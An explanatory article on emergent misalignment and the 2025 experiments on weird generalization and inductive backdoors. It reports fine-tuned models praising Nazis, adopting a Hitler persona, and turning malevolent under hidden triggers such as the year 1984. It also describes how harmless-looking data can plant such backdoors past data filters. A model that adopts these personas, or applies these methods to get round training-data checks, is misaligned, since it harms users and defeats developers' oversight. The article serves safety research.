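# Weird generalization and inductive backdoors: the December 2025 fine-tuning experiments of Owain Evans's group

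## February to November 2025: emergent misalignment, the result that came first

Weird generalization occurs when training a large language model on a small and very narrow set of examples changes its behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover, in ways that are hard to predict from the examples. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, introduced the term in December 2025. The paper also described inductive backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour even though nobody put them in its training data. Co-author Owain Evans directs Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, California.

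The December work grew out of a finding that Evans's group had published in February of the same year. The group had trained GPT-4o, then the OpenAI model behind most versions of ChatGPT, to write computer code with security holes. The resulting model wrote bad code, as expected, but it also praised the Nazis and recommended that AI enslave humanity, in conversations unrelated to programming. The group named this emergent misalignment: broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. ("Misaligned" is the field's word for an AI system whose behaviour departs from human values and intentions.)

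### Fine-tuning, personas and backdoors

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example answers more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example answer. The loss is therefore large when the model gives that answer almost no probability, and it falls towards zero as the probability approaches one.

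Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned matrix is W = W₀ + AB, where A and B are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension r, the rank, is far smaller than the dimensions of W₀. If W₀ is 5,120 by 5,120, a rank-1 addition has 10,240 trainable numbers instead of about 26 million. Much of the 2025 research used additions of this kind, and their small size makes the breadth of the resulting changes in behavior more striking.

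A persona is a set of behaviours and assumptions expressed in a model's answers, not necessarily one coherent character. One example is the polite, helpful assistant in ChatGPT, which developers train into the model after pretraining. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In an ordinary backdoor, the training data contain both the trigger and the behaviour. For example, they might include malicious answers whenever the year is 2027 and normal answers otherwise.

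### The insecure-code experiment

Evans's group discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. When asked, the model described itself with words like "bold", although the data never mentioned risk. They then repeated the exercise with insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The researchers investigated further because of the alignment rating. They found that the model refused to give a napalm recipe but gave alarming answers to harmless questions about boredom, or about humans and AI.

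The dataset consisted of 6,000 requests for simple code, each with an answer that contained a vulnerability. Neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw, so a user who trusted the code might have run it. Betley, Tan and colleagues presented *Emergent Misalignment* at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025, and it appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

The group measured the effect by asking the model free-form questions, eight of them in the main test. For instance, they asked for its one wish or for three thoughts about humans and AIs. They sampled many answers to each question because the model can answer normally one time and maliciously the next. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0%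 for the original GPT-4o. Quanta Magazine reported a rate of 5.9% on a larger group of questions. The often-quoted 20% figure therefore applies to questions that bring out the effect well, and most of the model's answers were still ordinary.

The group built control datasets to test whether training on any code, or any damage to the model's safety training, would have the same effect. Evans (2025) described the results in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given that April. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment. A "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, also gave almost no misaligned answers to the neutral questions, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a weakened tendency to refuse.

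The most informative control kept the insecure code and changed the request. Here the user asked for vulnerable code and gave a benign reason, such as a class on computer security. The misalignment all but vanished. Since the answers were still insecure code, the flaws in them cannot have been enough to cause the effect. The difference lay in what the examples implied about the assistant: in one dataset it harmed a novice without a word, in the other it did what a teacher had asked. (Inoculation prompting, a countermeasure from later in 2025, likewise changes the request and not the answer.)

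Later experiments by the same group gave similar evidence. The group fine-tuned base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants, and so have no safety training to undo. According to Betley and colleagues' conference slides, misaligned answers reached 58% when the prompt format labelled the speaker as an assistant, and under 6% when it labelled the speaker as a second user. The fine-tuning seems to change mainly the assistant character, and to affect the model's other writing much less.

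Training data without code could also cause misalignment. The group prompted a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another model on the sequences without the evil instruction. The sequences contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 1488 (a neo-Nazi code), and the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, at least when the test questions imitated the format of the training prompts. The researchers also created a backdoor by training a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. This model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so it would look normal to anyone who tested it without the trigger.

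The effect varied between models. The newer GPT-4.1 showed more of it than GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. The effect also grew with the size of the dataset. Putting the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them did not reproduce it.

### Why the broad change wins

Evans offered an early explanation in two parts. First, insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious assistant than a well-meaning one, so each training step that makes such code more likely also makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Second, although the model could fit the data by being malicious only when writing code, every example in the dataset is a bad one, and nothing in the training discourages malice elsewhere.

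The lack of anything opposing the broad change does not explain why it happens. A group that included Anna Soligo and Edward Turner studied this question directly. They had already made the effect easier to study by fine-tuning models on incorrect medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports instead of code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reported that every model they tested became misaligned, from half a billion parameters to 32 billion. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent. Quanta Magazine compared that 40% with the original study's 5.9%, which exaggerates the difference because the follow-up used eight open-ended questions, and the original study's rate on its selected questions was about 20%.

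The group then tried to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. Soligo and Turner describe the difficulty of this in a research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad answers to medical questions around 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions around 40% of the time. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not help. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up a sixth of the data, and below that share it learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one properly.

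What worked was a penalty. During training the group minimized, in effect,

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL(fine-tuned model, original model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original's on non-medical questions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers at all to the general questions. So the narrow solution exists, and a model can learn it.

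Fine-tuning does not reach the narrow solution unaided, however, and the researchers compared the two solutions to see why. The broad solution had a lower loss on the medical examples and required a smaller change to the weights. Its loss also rose more slowly as the researchers added random noise to the trained weights. When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model drifted back to the broad one.

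Oddly, general malice fits the medical data better than malice limited to medicine. In the discussion under the update, one of the researchers and several readers hypothesized that a narrowly misaligned model must carry an internal test, roughly "if this is medical, then give bad advice", and that it can never be perfectly certain of the result. Suppose that the model puts 95% on a question about jaw pain being medical. Its uncertainty adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss. If it wrongly puts only 1% on a question being medical, it adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and a few such errors outweigh many good predictions. A model that gives bad advice on everything avoids this extra loss. One reader objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions. Another raised a more difficult objection, that the hypothesis depends on the model already having a single concept that covers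 both bad medical advice and bad politics, and that the existence of this concept is what most needs explaining.

Evans answered this question in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast by pointing to the pretraining data. Text written by or about thoroughly bad characters is common in it, but it would hardly contain a personality as strange as an assistant that is kind and honest in everything except Python. Evans added that the group still had no full explanation, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a paper from November, describes the question as contested.

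### Persona features inside the model

The best evidence that something like a character is involved came from OpenAI in June 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first tested more kinds of training data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones.

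They also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives no example answers, only a score for each of its own. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for wrong answers in narrow fields, and it too became broadly misaligned. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, this result suggests that training draws on something already present in the model. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the retrained model's written reasoning.

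The researchers then analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activity and observing the answers. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, activates in ordinary text on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm and satire.

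Steering provides stronger evidence than a correlation because researchers change the suspected cause and observe the effect, but it is imprecise. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steered answers were sometimes incoherent, and that weakening the feature removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code but not from the one trained on bad legal advice. Soligo and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, and found that the resulting direction was nearly the same for models trained on different bad datasets. Removing that direction from a misaligned model restored much of its normal behaviour.

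Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on data written by people, with natural mistakes in it, produced less than 1% misaligned answers once they excluded models that had become incoherent. The clear, strong effect may therefore depend on synthetic data in which every answer is bad in the same way. Wang and colleagues also found that 120 examples of secure code almost entirely reversed the misalignment, but that result now looks less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly rapid recovery stemmed largely from differences in answer length. With the lengths evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

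### Out-of-context reasoning

Earlier research had shown that models can learn more from fine-tuning data than any single example contains. In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws a conclusion from facts scattered across its training data, without seeing them together in a prompt. In a 2023 experiment, which *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin speaking.

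*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested a harder inference. Each training document gave partial evidence about a hidden fact. The test questions took a different form, and a model could answer them well only if it had learned that fact. In one task, the hidden fact was the identity of "City 50337", and the training documents gave only its distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single document was enough to identify the city, but together they showed it was Paris. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could name the city's country and local food more often than a baseline would predict, with no written reasoning and no distances in the prompt. In another task, a model trained only on the results of single coin flips could state the coin's bias.

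The ability was inconsistent, with GPT-4 doing better than GPT-3.5 and the models failing completely on some mathematical functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a similar difference between models in a task closer to personas. GPT-4o could use facts it had learned earlier about fictitious chatbots to infer which of them had produced its later training examples, but GPT-4o mini could not. This ability is a safety concern because removing every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

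These experiments, on subjects such as Paris and a biased coin, involved no malice, and the persona explanation of emergent misalignment does not obviously require it either. OpenAI proposed predicting the outcome of fine-tuning by asking, "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and how that person would behave elsewhere, which one can ask about any task. Yet nearly all the datasets that had produced the broad change by November 2025 consisted of insecure code, harmful advice or something equally bad. It remained possible that models have an unusually strong and unified concept of badness, and that only bad data produces the effect. In December, Betley and colleagues argued instead that emergent misalignment is one instance of something general, and that harmless data can shift a model just as far.

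## December 2025: narrow datasets that changed a model's persona or beliefs

Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-4.1 with datasets that contained no insecure code, bad advice or other harmful answers. In four of their experiments, they trained the model to give short answers on one small subject, then asked it about something else. They replicated some experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4.1, though it could be much weaker in open models.

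### Outdated bird names

In the first experiment, every prompt asks for a bird species and every answer is an outdated name, such as "Arctic Yager" or "Black-capped Titmouse". The 208 names come from *The Birds of America* (1838) by the naturalist John James Audubon, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Evans co-wrote. Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, so it used 624 examples, counting repeats.

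The researchers then asked the model about subjects such as disease, banking, immigration and the roles of men and women. It often answered as if it were the 19th century. It said the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

These two answers don't belong to the same year. The telegraph was new in the 1840s, but the country had 38 states only from 1876 to 1889. It had 26 when Audubon finished his book. The model seems to have learned the century in general rather than a particular date or author. Clarke and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a much smaller model on the same names. They checked 220 answers that an automated judge had labelled as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. Much of the rest had only archaic or historical fragments.

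### German cities and Israeli dishes

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to use the German names that many cities in present-day Poland and Czechia had when they belonged to Germany. Wrocław, for example, was Breslau until 1945. The model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Few people would have predicted those decades from the training data alone, since Breslau was also the city's name in 1880 and many Germans still call it that today. Perhaps the model associates these names with the world wars because so much writing about them does.

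The third experiment is closer to something a company might do by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the model to name an Israeli food whenever a user asked for a dish, and it then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. This looks more like a change of opinion than the adoption of a historical period or an obvious character.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which OpenAI had found its "toxic persona" feature, to compare feature activity before and after fine-tuning. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features related to Israeli food had not, even though the training data covered only food. The fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a broad association with the country, which could explain both the dishes and the political answers. Several quite different features seemed to contribute, but a rise in activity doesn't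 by itself show that these features caused the political answers.

### Ninety facts about Hitler

Evans told Qureshi that the group also wanted to know whether a model could become misaligned when its training data contained no bad behaviour, even of a narrow kind. The researchers wrote 90 questions and answers on personal matters, such as a favourite composer, soup or philosopher, and deliberately left out politics. All the answers matched Hitler's biography, but each was harmless and also true of other people; many people like Wagner, for example.

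After fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and correctly named Hitler's mother. It also gave malicious answers about politics and its plans for its life, including a wish to reclaim territory for Germany. In the insecure-code experiment, researchers had to infer that the model had taken on a malicious character, whereas this model's answers identified the character by name.

This is another case of out-of-context reasoning, since no single example identifies Hitler. Weak clues quickly become strong when combined. Suppose, for illustration, that each fact is true of one person in ten and that the facts are independent. Ten facts would then fit only one person in ten billion, which is more people than are alive, and the dataset has ninety facts. Real biographical facts aren't independent, so the true odds are less extreme.

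A filter that inspects training examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. Evans conceded that a human reader might guess the answer after seeing a few, because Hitler is so famous. The same method could work with much more obscure people whom the model knows and the reader doesn't. (The group also made a version in which the persona appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.)

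### The Bayesian explanation

The researchers explain these results with Bayes' rule, and use the bird names as their example. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after one has seen data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis before taking the data into account. The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Here D is the set of 208 prompts and answers, and each H is a persona the assistant might have.

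The first two personas to compare are the modern one that GPT-4.1 normally has and an old one that lives in the 19th century. A modern assistant would hardly ever answer with an obsolete bird name, let alone 208 times in a row, so P(D | old) is far greater than P(D | modern). The bird names separate the personas more clearly than insecure code does, because careless but well-meaning programmers often write insecure code, whereas almost nobody alive uses only obsolete bird names.

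But there is another candidate: a birds-only persona, which is old-fashioned when the question is about birds and modern otherwise. It gives the same answers as the old persona to every prompt in the dataset, so P(D | birds-only) = P(D | old). It also looks easy to learn, because all the prompts ask for a bird. If one divides Bayes' rule for the old persona by Bayes' rule for the birds-only persona, the equal likelihoods cancel, and so does P(D):

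P(old | D) / P(birds-only | D) = P(old) / P(birds-only)

The data fit both personas equally well, however many bird names they contain. If the fine-tuned model is old-fashioned about everything, the prior must be the reason.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the priors are 99% for the modern persona, 0.9% for the old one and 0.1% for the birds-only one. Suppose also that each training answer is 100 times as likely under either old-fashioned persona as under the modern one.

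| Examples seen | Modern | Old | Birds-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 45.2% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 89.1% | 9.9% |
| 208 | almost 0% | 90% | 10% |

Two examples are enough to make the modern persona very unlikely. The old persona is nine times as likely as the birds-only one both at the start and at the end.

Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps and does not literally carry out this calculation. The researchers suggest only that neural networks perform a very approximate form of Bayesian inference, and they expect GPT-4.1 to have limited ability to make clever deductions during training.

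*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, has since put the idea in more general terms. It proposes that a model learns a distribution over characters in pretraining, and that later training provides evidence about which of them the assistant is. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who uses obsolete bird names is more likely to think that there are 38 states, so training on the names makes that answer more probable too. Training still produces a distribution, so the same model can give a 19th-century answer one time and a modern answer the next. This account explains why training favors a 19th-century persona over a modern one, but it doesn't by itself explain why training favors it over a persona that is old-fashioned only about birds.

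### Where the prior might come from

Betley and colleagues give two possible reasons for the prior. The first is that the birds-only persona is more complex and fine-tuning penalizes complexity. They cite as evidence the bad-medical-advice experiments in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, where the narrow solution typically needed a larger overall change to the weights, as measured by parameter norm.

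A preference for small norms works like a prior. Let Δ be the change to the weights, and assume that its probability follows a bell curve centred on no change, with a width σ. Then

−log P(Δ | D) = total loss on D + ‖Δ‖² / 2σ² + a constant

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller norm is more probable. Training briefly from the original weights has a similar effect to an explicit penalty, since a few hundred small steps can't move the weights very far.

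The medical result is only indirect evidence about birds. The researchers had not measured norms in their own experiments, and proposed doing so as a further test. The general medical solution also fitted its training data better than the narrow one, whereas the Bayesian argument assumes that both fit equally well. Even a small difference in fit could matter. Suppose that a birds-only persona is 95% certain, on each prompt, that the question is about birds, and gives a modern name otherwise. Over 208 examples this divides its likelihood by about 43,000, which would explain why it loses with hardly any need for a prior. At 99.9% certainty the factor is only 1.2. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because the training prompts all amount to "Name a bird species", so the prior still explains most of the result.

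The second reason, which Evans also gave for emergent misalignment, is the make-up of the pretraining text. GPT-4.1's pretraining text includes many real and fictional speakers from the 19th century, and the researchers assume it includes none who are 19th-century only on the subject of birds. The model should therefore devote more of its capacity to representing speakers who are 19th-century in general. The researchers add that so little training with LoRA probably leaves the model's representations mostly unchanged, so it has to fit the data with those it already has.

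This explanation is plausible, but the researchers call it speculation, and it doesn't rule out every alternative. A modern birdwatcher who answers from Audubon's book would fit the data at least as well as a 19th-century speaker, and modern writing about Audubon is not rare. The researchers suggest testing the idea by changing a model's earlier training data and checking whether it generalizes differently.

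An experiment on insecure code gives some support to the part about limited training. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, hypothesized that methods like LoRA push a model into a general shift in personality because they restrict how much it can change. Cundy tried LoRA ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. The decline at higher ranks fits the hypothesis. The lower misalignment at the smallest ranks fits less well, unless those models had too few trainable parameters to learn the task properly.

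### Strengthening existing circuits

A commenter on the forum post by Betley and colleagues offered an explanation based on circuits (parts of a network that together perform some function) rather than probabilities. In this explanation, a pretrained model already has circuits for acting like a 19th-century person or a generic misaligned AI. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the loss, strengthens any circuit that makes the training answers more probable. The 19th-century circuit already makes obsolete bird names more probable, so strengthening it reduces the loss straight away, whereas a birds-only circuit would have to develop from scratch. The strengthened circuit then affects answers on other subjects too.

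This is close to the Bayesian account, with existing circuits instead of a high prior. But the reader added that fine-tuning may build narrow behaviours at the same time, and that people notice the broad ones more because they are more coherent and obvious. If so, a few striking experiments would be poor evidence of how often the broad change predominates.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a related idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in the model's internal activity reflected the speaker's described character. These differences overlapped by about half across four unrelated subjects, hundreds of times more than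 expected by chance.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while blocking the shared dimensions of activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random dimensions had no effect. Adding activity along the shared dimensions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

In this model, then, broad misalignment depends on something that existed before the harmful training. Other results from the study are harder to fit into the circuit explanation. Blocking the dimensions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so blocking them did not separate the narrow change from the broad one. The first training step on harmless chat moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on insecure code did. The study covers only misalignment, and a 19th-century persona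 might work differently.

### An explanation after the fact

Betley and colleagues describe their account as post hoc, since they devised it after seeing the results, and they distinguish this from predicting what a new dataset will do. The main difficulty is that nobody has measured the prior, so one can choose it to suit the outcome. Swapping the invented priors for the old and birds-only personas makes the birds-only persona nine times as likely as the old one, and Bayes' rule then explains a model that stayed modern on every subject except birds just as well.

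Another forum reader suggested a test that mixes the bird names with modern answers to a variety of prompts, so that the old persona would fit part of the data badly. The reader argued that if the birds-only persona is harder to represent, the model might need more bird examples to become equally good at using the old names.

Clarke and colleagues later ran a related experiment on two small open models and found that contrasting examples do change which explanation a model learns. Depending on what else was in the data, the same obsolete names produced either almost no 19th-century persona or a strong one that appeared mainly when the prompt contained a particular cue. This fits a Bayesian account, in which evidence against a general persona should favour a conditional one, but the account did not predict that the names alone would have so little effect in these models. People in general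 find such effects hard to forecast. When Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to predict what 64 datasets would do to a model, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing.

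## December 2025: inductive backdoors and the forum discussion

The Hitler persona would make a poor hidden attack, because anyone could discover it by asking the model its name. Betley and colleagues found that they could hide it with a backdoor, which confined the persona to prompts with a certain format. The model behaved normally otherwise.

The training data for that version still contained the trigger, although every answer in it was harmless. An ordinary backdoor is easier to spot, because a careful reviewer could find both the trigger and the harmful behavior by reading the training examples. With an inductive backdoor, neither appears in the training data, and the model infers both by generalizing from the examples and combining them with its existing knowledge.

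"Training data" here means the fine-tuning data. GPT-4.1 had already learned the plots of famous films and the order of the US presidents in pretraining, and the group's two inductive backdoors depend on that information. A model without information about the Terminator films could not have learned the backdoor based on them.

The researchers also see a legitimate use for inductive backdoors in building "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately created flaw that safety researchers study and practise detecting. If the training data contain examples of the bad behaviour, the model may have memorized it, which makes the model a poor stand-in for one that went wrong by itself. An inductive backdoor avoids this problem because the bad behaviour comes entirely from generalization.

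### The Terminator experiment

In *The Terminator*, released and mostly set in 1984, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine with orders to kill Sarah Connor. In *Terminator 2* and later films, he plays a machine with orders to protect people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that match the good character. When they told the model in the prompt that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the character in the first film, even though this trigger never appears in the dataset.

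To produce this result, the model has to recognize the character from its goals, connect the year with the first film, and recall that the character was a killer in it. These steps aren't written out in the training examples or the prompt, so this is another case of out-of-context reasoning.

The Bayesian argument about the bird names also applies here. A persona that is the film character, and therefore kills in 1984, fits the training examples about as well as a persona that protects people in every year, so the outcome depends mostly on the prior. The pretraining text presumably contains a great deal about Schwarzenegger's character and very little about a machine with the same goals and no history of killing.

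In the insecure-code experiment, a reviewer could have objected to the training answers because they were harmful to the user, but the answers here all express good intentions. Adding more of them might not help, because further details about the good character would also make the films easier to identify.

### The nth president

The researchers built their other inductive backdoor from the numbered order of US presidents. Each trigger is a string of digits that are random except for a number n in a fixed position, and the matching behaviour is to act like the nth president. In "57201609", for instance, the fifth and sixth digits are 16, so the string stands for Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and then tested the model on those presidents' triggers.

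Such a string is ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know which position matters. The same eight digits, read from other positions, could stand for George Washington (01), William Henry Harrison (09) or James Garfield (20). To identify the missing presidents, the model has to learn which position matters and that the number there gives the order of the presidents, then apply the rule to a number it never saw in that position. Memorizing which strings go with which presidents would fit the training examples just as well but wouldn't help with the missing ones.

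The missing presidents are therefore an important part of the design. Evans (2026) concedes in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a short introduction to the subject, that researchers often don't know for sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it.

The result varied from run to run. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. With some seeds, the model stayed around chance on the missing presidents. With others, it went rapidly from chance to perfect accuracy during the second epoch. Chance was 0.83 on the researchers' measure, so the jump is smaller than "from chance to perfect" suggests. (A chance level that high can arise when most of the correct answers are "no". If one pairing of string and president in six is right, a model that always answers "no" scores 0.83.)

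The training loss showed no such jump. It fell smoothly, and in much the same way whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

This pattern led the researchers to compare the successful runs to grokking, though they say only that the transition "resembles" it. In grokking, a network learns its training examples but does badly on new ones for some time, then suddenly gets those right too. The classic cases are small networks trained on arithmetic, where the delay can be very long. A common interpretation is that the network first memorizes the examples and later settles on a general rule. The successful presidents runs also improve suddenly on unseen cases without a matching change in the training loss, but they do so by the second pass through the data. The researchers know of no earlier example of such a transition in out-of-context generalization by a frontier model (one of the most capable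 models of its time).

Evans suggests that in inductive cases like these, part of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model learns to compress the data. A single rule about digits and presidents is much shorter than a list of strings, and the jump in accuracy may be the point where the model finds the rule. Accuracy curves alone can't confirm this, because they don't show what changed inside the model.

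Because some seeds fail, an attacker would have to check whether the backdoor had formed. For a developer, one clean model doesn't prove that the dataset is safe, and the training loss doesn't indicate whether a backdoor has formed. The failed seeds also complicate the Bayesian explanation. Runs that differ only in their seed start from the same pretrained model and use the same examples, so the prior and the likelihoods should be the same each time. Since the outcomes differ, chance events during training must also matter.

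The presidents experiment is in one respect less surprising than the Terminator one, because its training data show the general pattern many times and the model extends it to new cases. The Terminator data contain no example in which changing the year makes a good character bad.

### The discussion on LessWrong

The group posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. One reader at first thought the model in the Terminator experiment had made a strangely specific inference, from a set of good intentions to a particular Schwarzenegger character in a particular year. The result made more sense to the reader after looking at the training goals in the paper, which were benevolent but also specific enough that anyone familiar with the films would recognize them.

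Jorio Cocola, replying for Betley and colleagues, agreed that someone who knows the films well might have predicted the result. But Cocola argued that in practice developers won't know in advance which extrapolations a model's background knowledge makes possible. The Terminator example was a proof of concept, and the group hoped others would look for less obvious cases.

Cocola added that the films also support the opposite prediction. In *Terminator Genisys* the good machine, Pops, has been protecting Sarah Connor since 1973 and still protects her in 1984. The fine-tuning data included Pops's statement about 1973. A model could reasonably have concluded that it should protect her in 1984 too, yet it sometimes chose the villain.

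This makes the result more surprising, because the little that the data implied about 1984 was benevolent. It also shows that the effect is less reliable than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states without qualification that the model adopts the bad character's goals, whereas Cocola wrote that it does so "sometimes". If training leaves the model with a distribution over personas, it should give a mixture of answers. The villain may appear at all because the first film is much better known than *Genisys*.

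Cocola also pointed out that the result conflicts with a simple view of fine-tuning, in which training makes the example words and their near-synonyms more probable. On that view, training a model to say "protect" should favour words like "defend" over "kill". The experiment is good evidence against this view, but emergent misalignment had already provided such evidence.

The point about unknown extrapolations matters more, because it limits a possible remedy. Betley and colleagues didn't test any countermeasures, but they expected inoculation prompting to help. In this method, developers explicitly request the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model ties it to the request and doesn't show it otherwise. They must therefore already know which behaviour they want to prevent. That is easy once they have recognized the Terminator in the data, but much harder before then, because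 the data looks like a list of kind intentions.

Another reader asked how the group had run such experiments, because OpenAI's moderation checks had blocked the reader's own attempt at similar fine-tuning through the company's developer interface (API). Evans answered that OpenAI had disabled the checks for the group as part of a programme for researchers. Evans believed that some of the experiments would not trigger the checks anyway, and noted that others work on open models, where no company's checks apply.

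The researchers write in the abstract that the generalization they observed "may be difficult to avoid by filtering out suspicious data". This is plausible, because the examples are individually harmless. However, the group did not test whether existing methods for detecting suspicious data would catch its datasets, or whether existing backdoor detectors would find an inductive backdoor. It also didn't study realistic attacks, such as slipping examples into the much larger datasets that companies use for pretraining. The experiments therefore show that these datasets can change a model, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could get them past a company's defences.

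The suggestion to mix modern answers into the bird data came from the same thread. One reader there compared the model's behaviour to human stereotyping, in which a person jumps to the most obvious conclusion from a few associations without reflecting on why. The reader wondered whether developers could reduce the effect by guiding models to think about their own training. The comparison fits the Israeli-dishes experiment, where a preference for certain foods turned into a set of political opinions. It fits the presidents experiment less well, because the successful models learned an exact rule and applied it correctly. Reflection might not help there, since a model that thought harder about the strings could find the rule sooner.

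### Reactions outside the forum

The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted the paper's abstract on January 12 in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, adding only the comment "Fascinating research". The more detailed claims on the page come from reader comments.

A commenter called Rontea treated the result as a supply-chain problem, in which an attacker corrupts a component that other people then build into their products. Rontea argued that any model that users can fine-tune is at risk, and recommended monitoring models' internal activity for anomalies and perhaps using cryptography to audit fine-tuning. The concern is reasonable for a company that trains on data from strangers, though it depends on the attack working outside the laboratory, which the group had not tested.

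Clive Robinson, another commenter, quoted a stronger claim from the paper's discussion section, that "filtering out malicious examples or identifying backdoors would likely fail". Robinson supported it with an argument from cryptography: two parties who have some choice in how they express themselves can use that choice to carry a hidden meaning, and with a shared code an observer can't detect it. An inductive backdoor resembles such a code, except that the key is common knowledge of a film rather than a secret. A filter could be a language model that also knows the Terminator films, and it might recognize the character as GPT-4.1 did if it read the whole dataset together. The cryptographic argument shows that no filter can catch everything, but not that filtering these datasets would fail.

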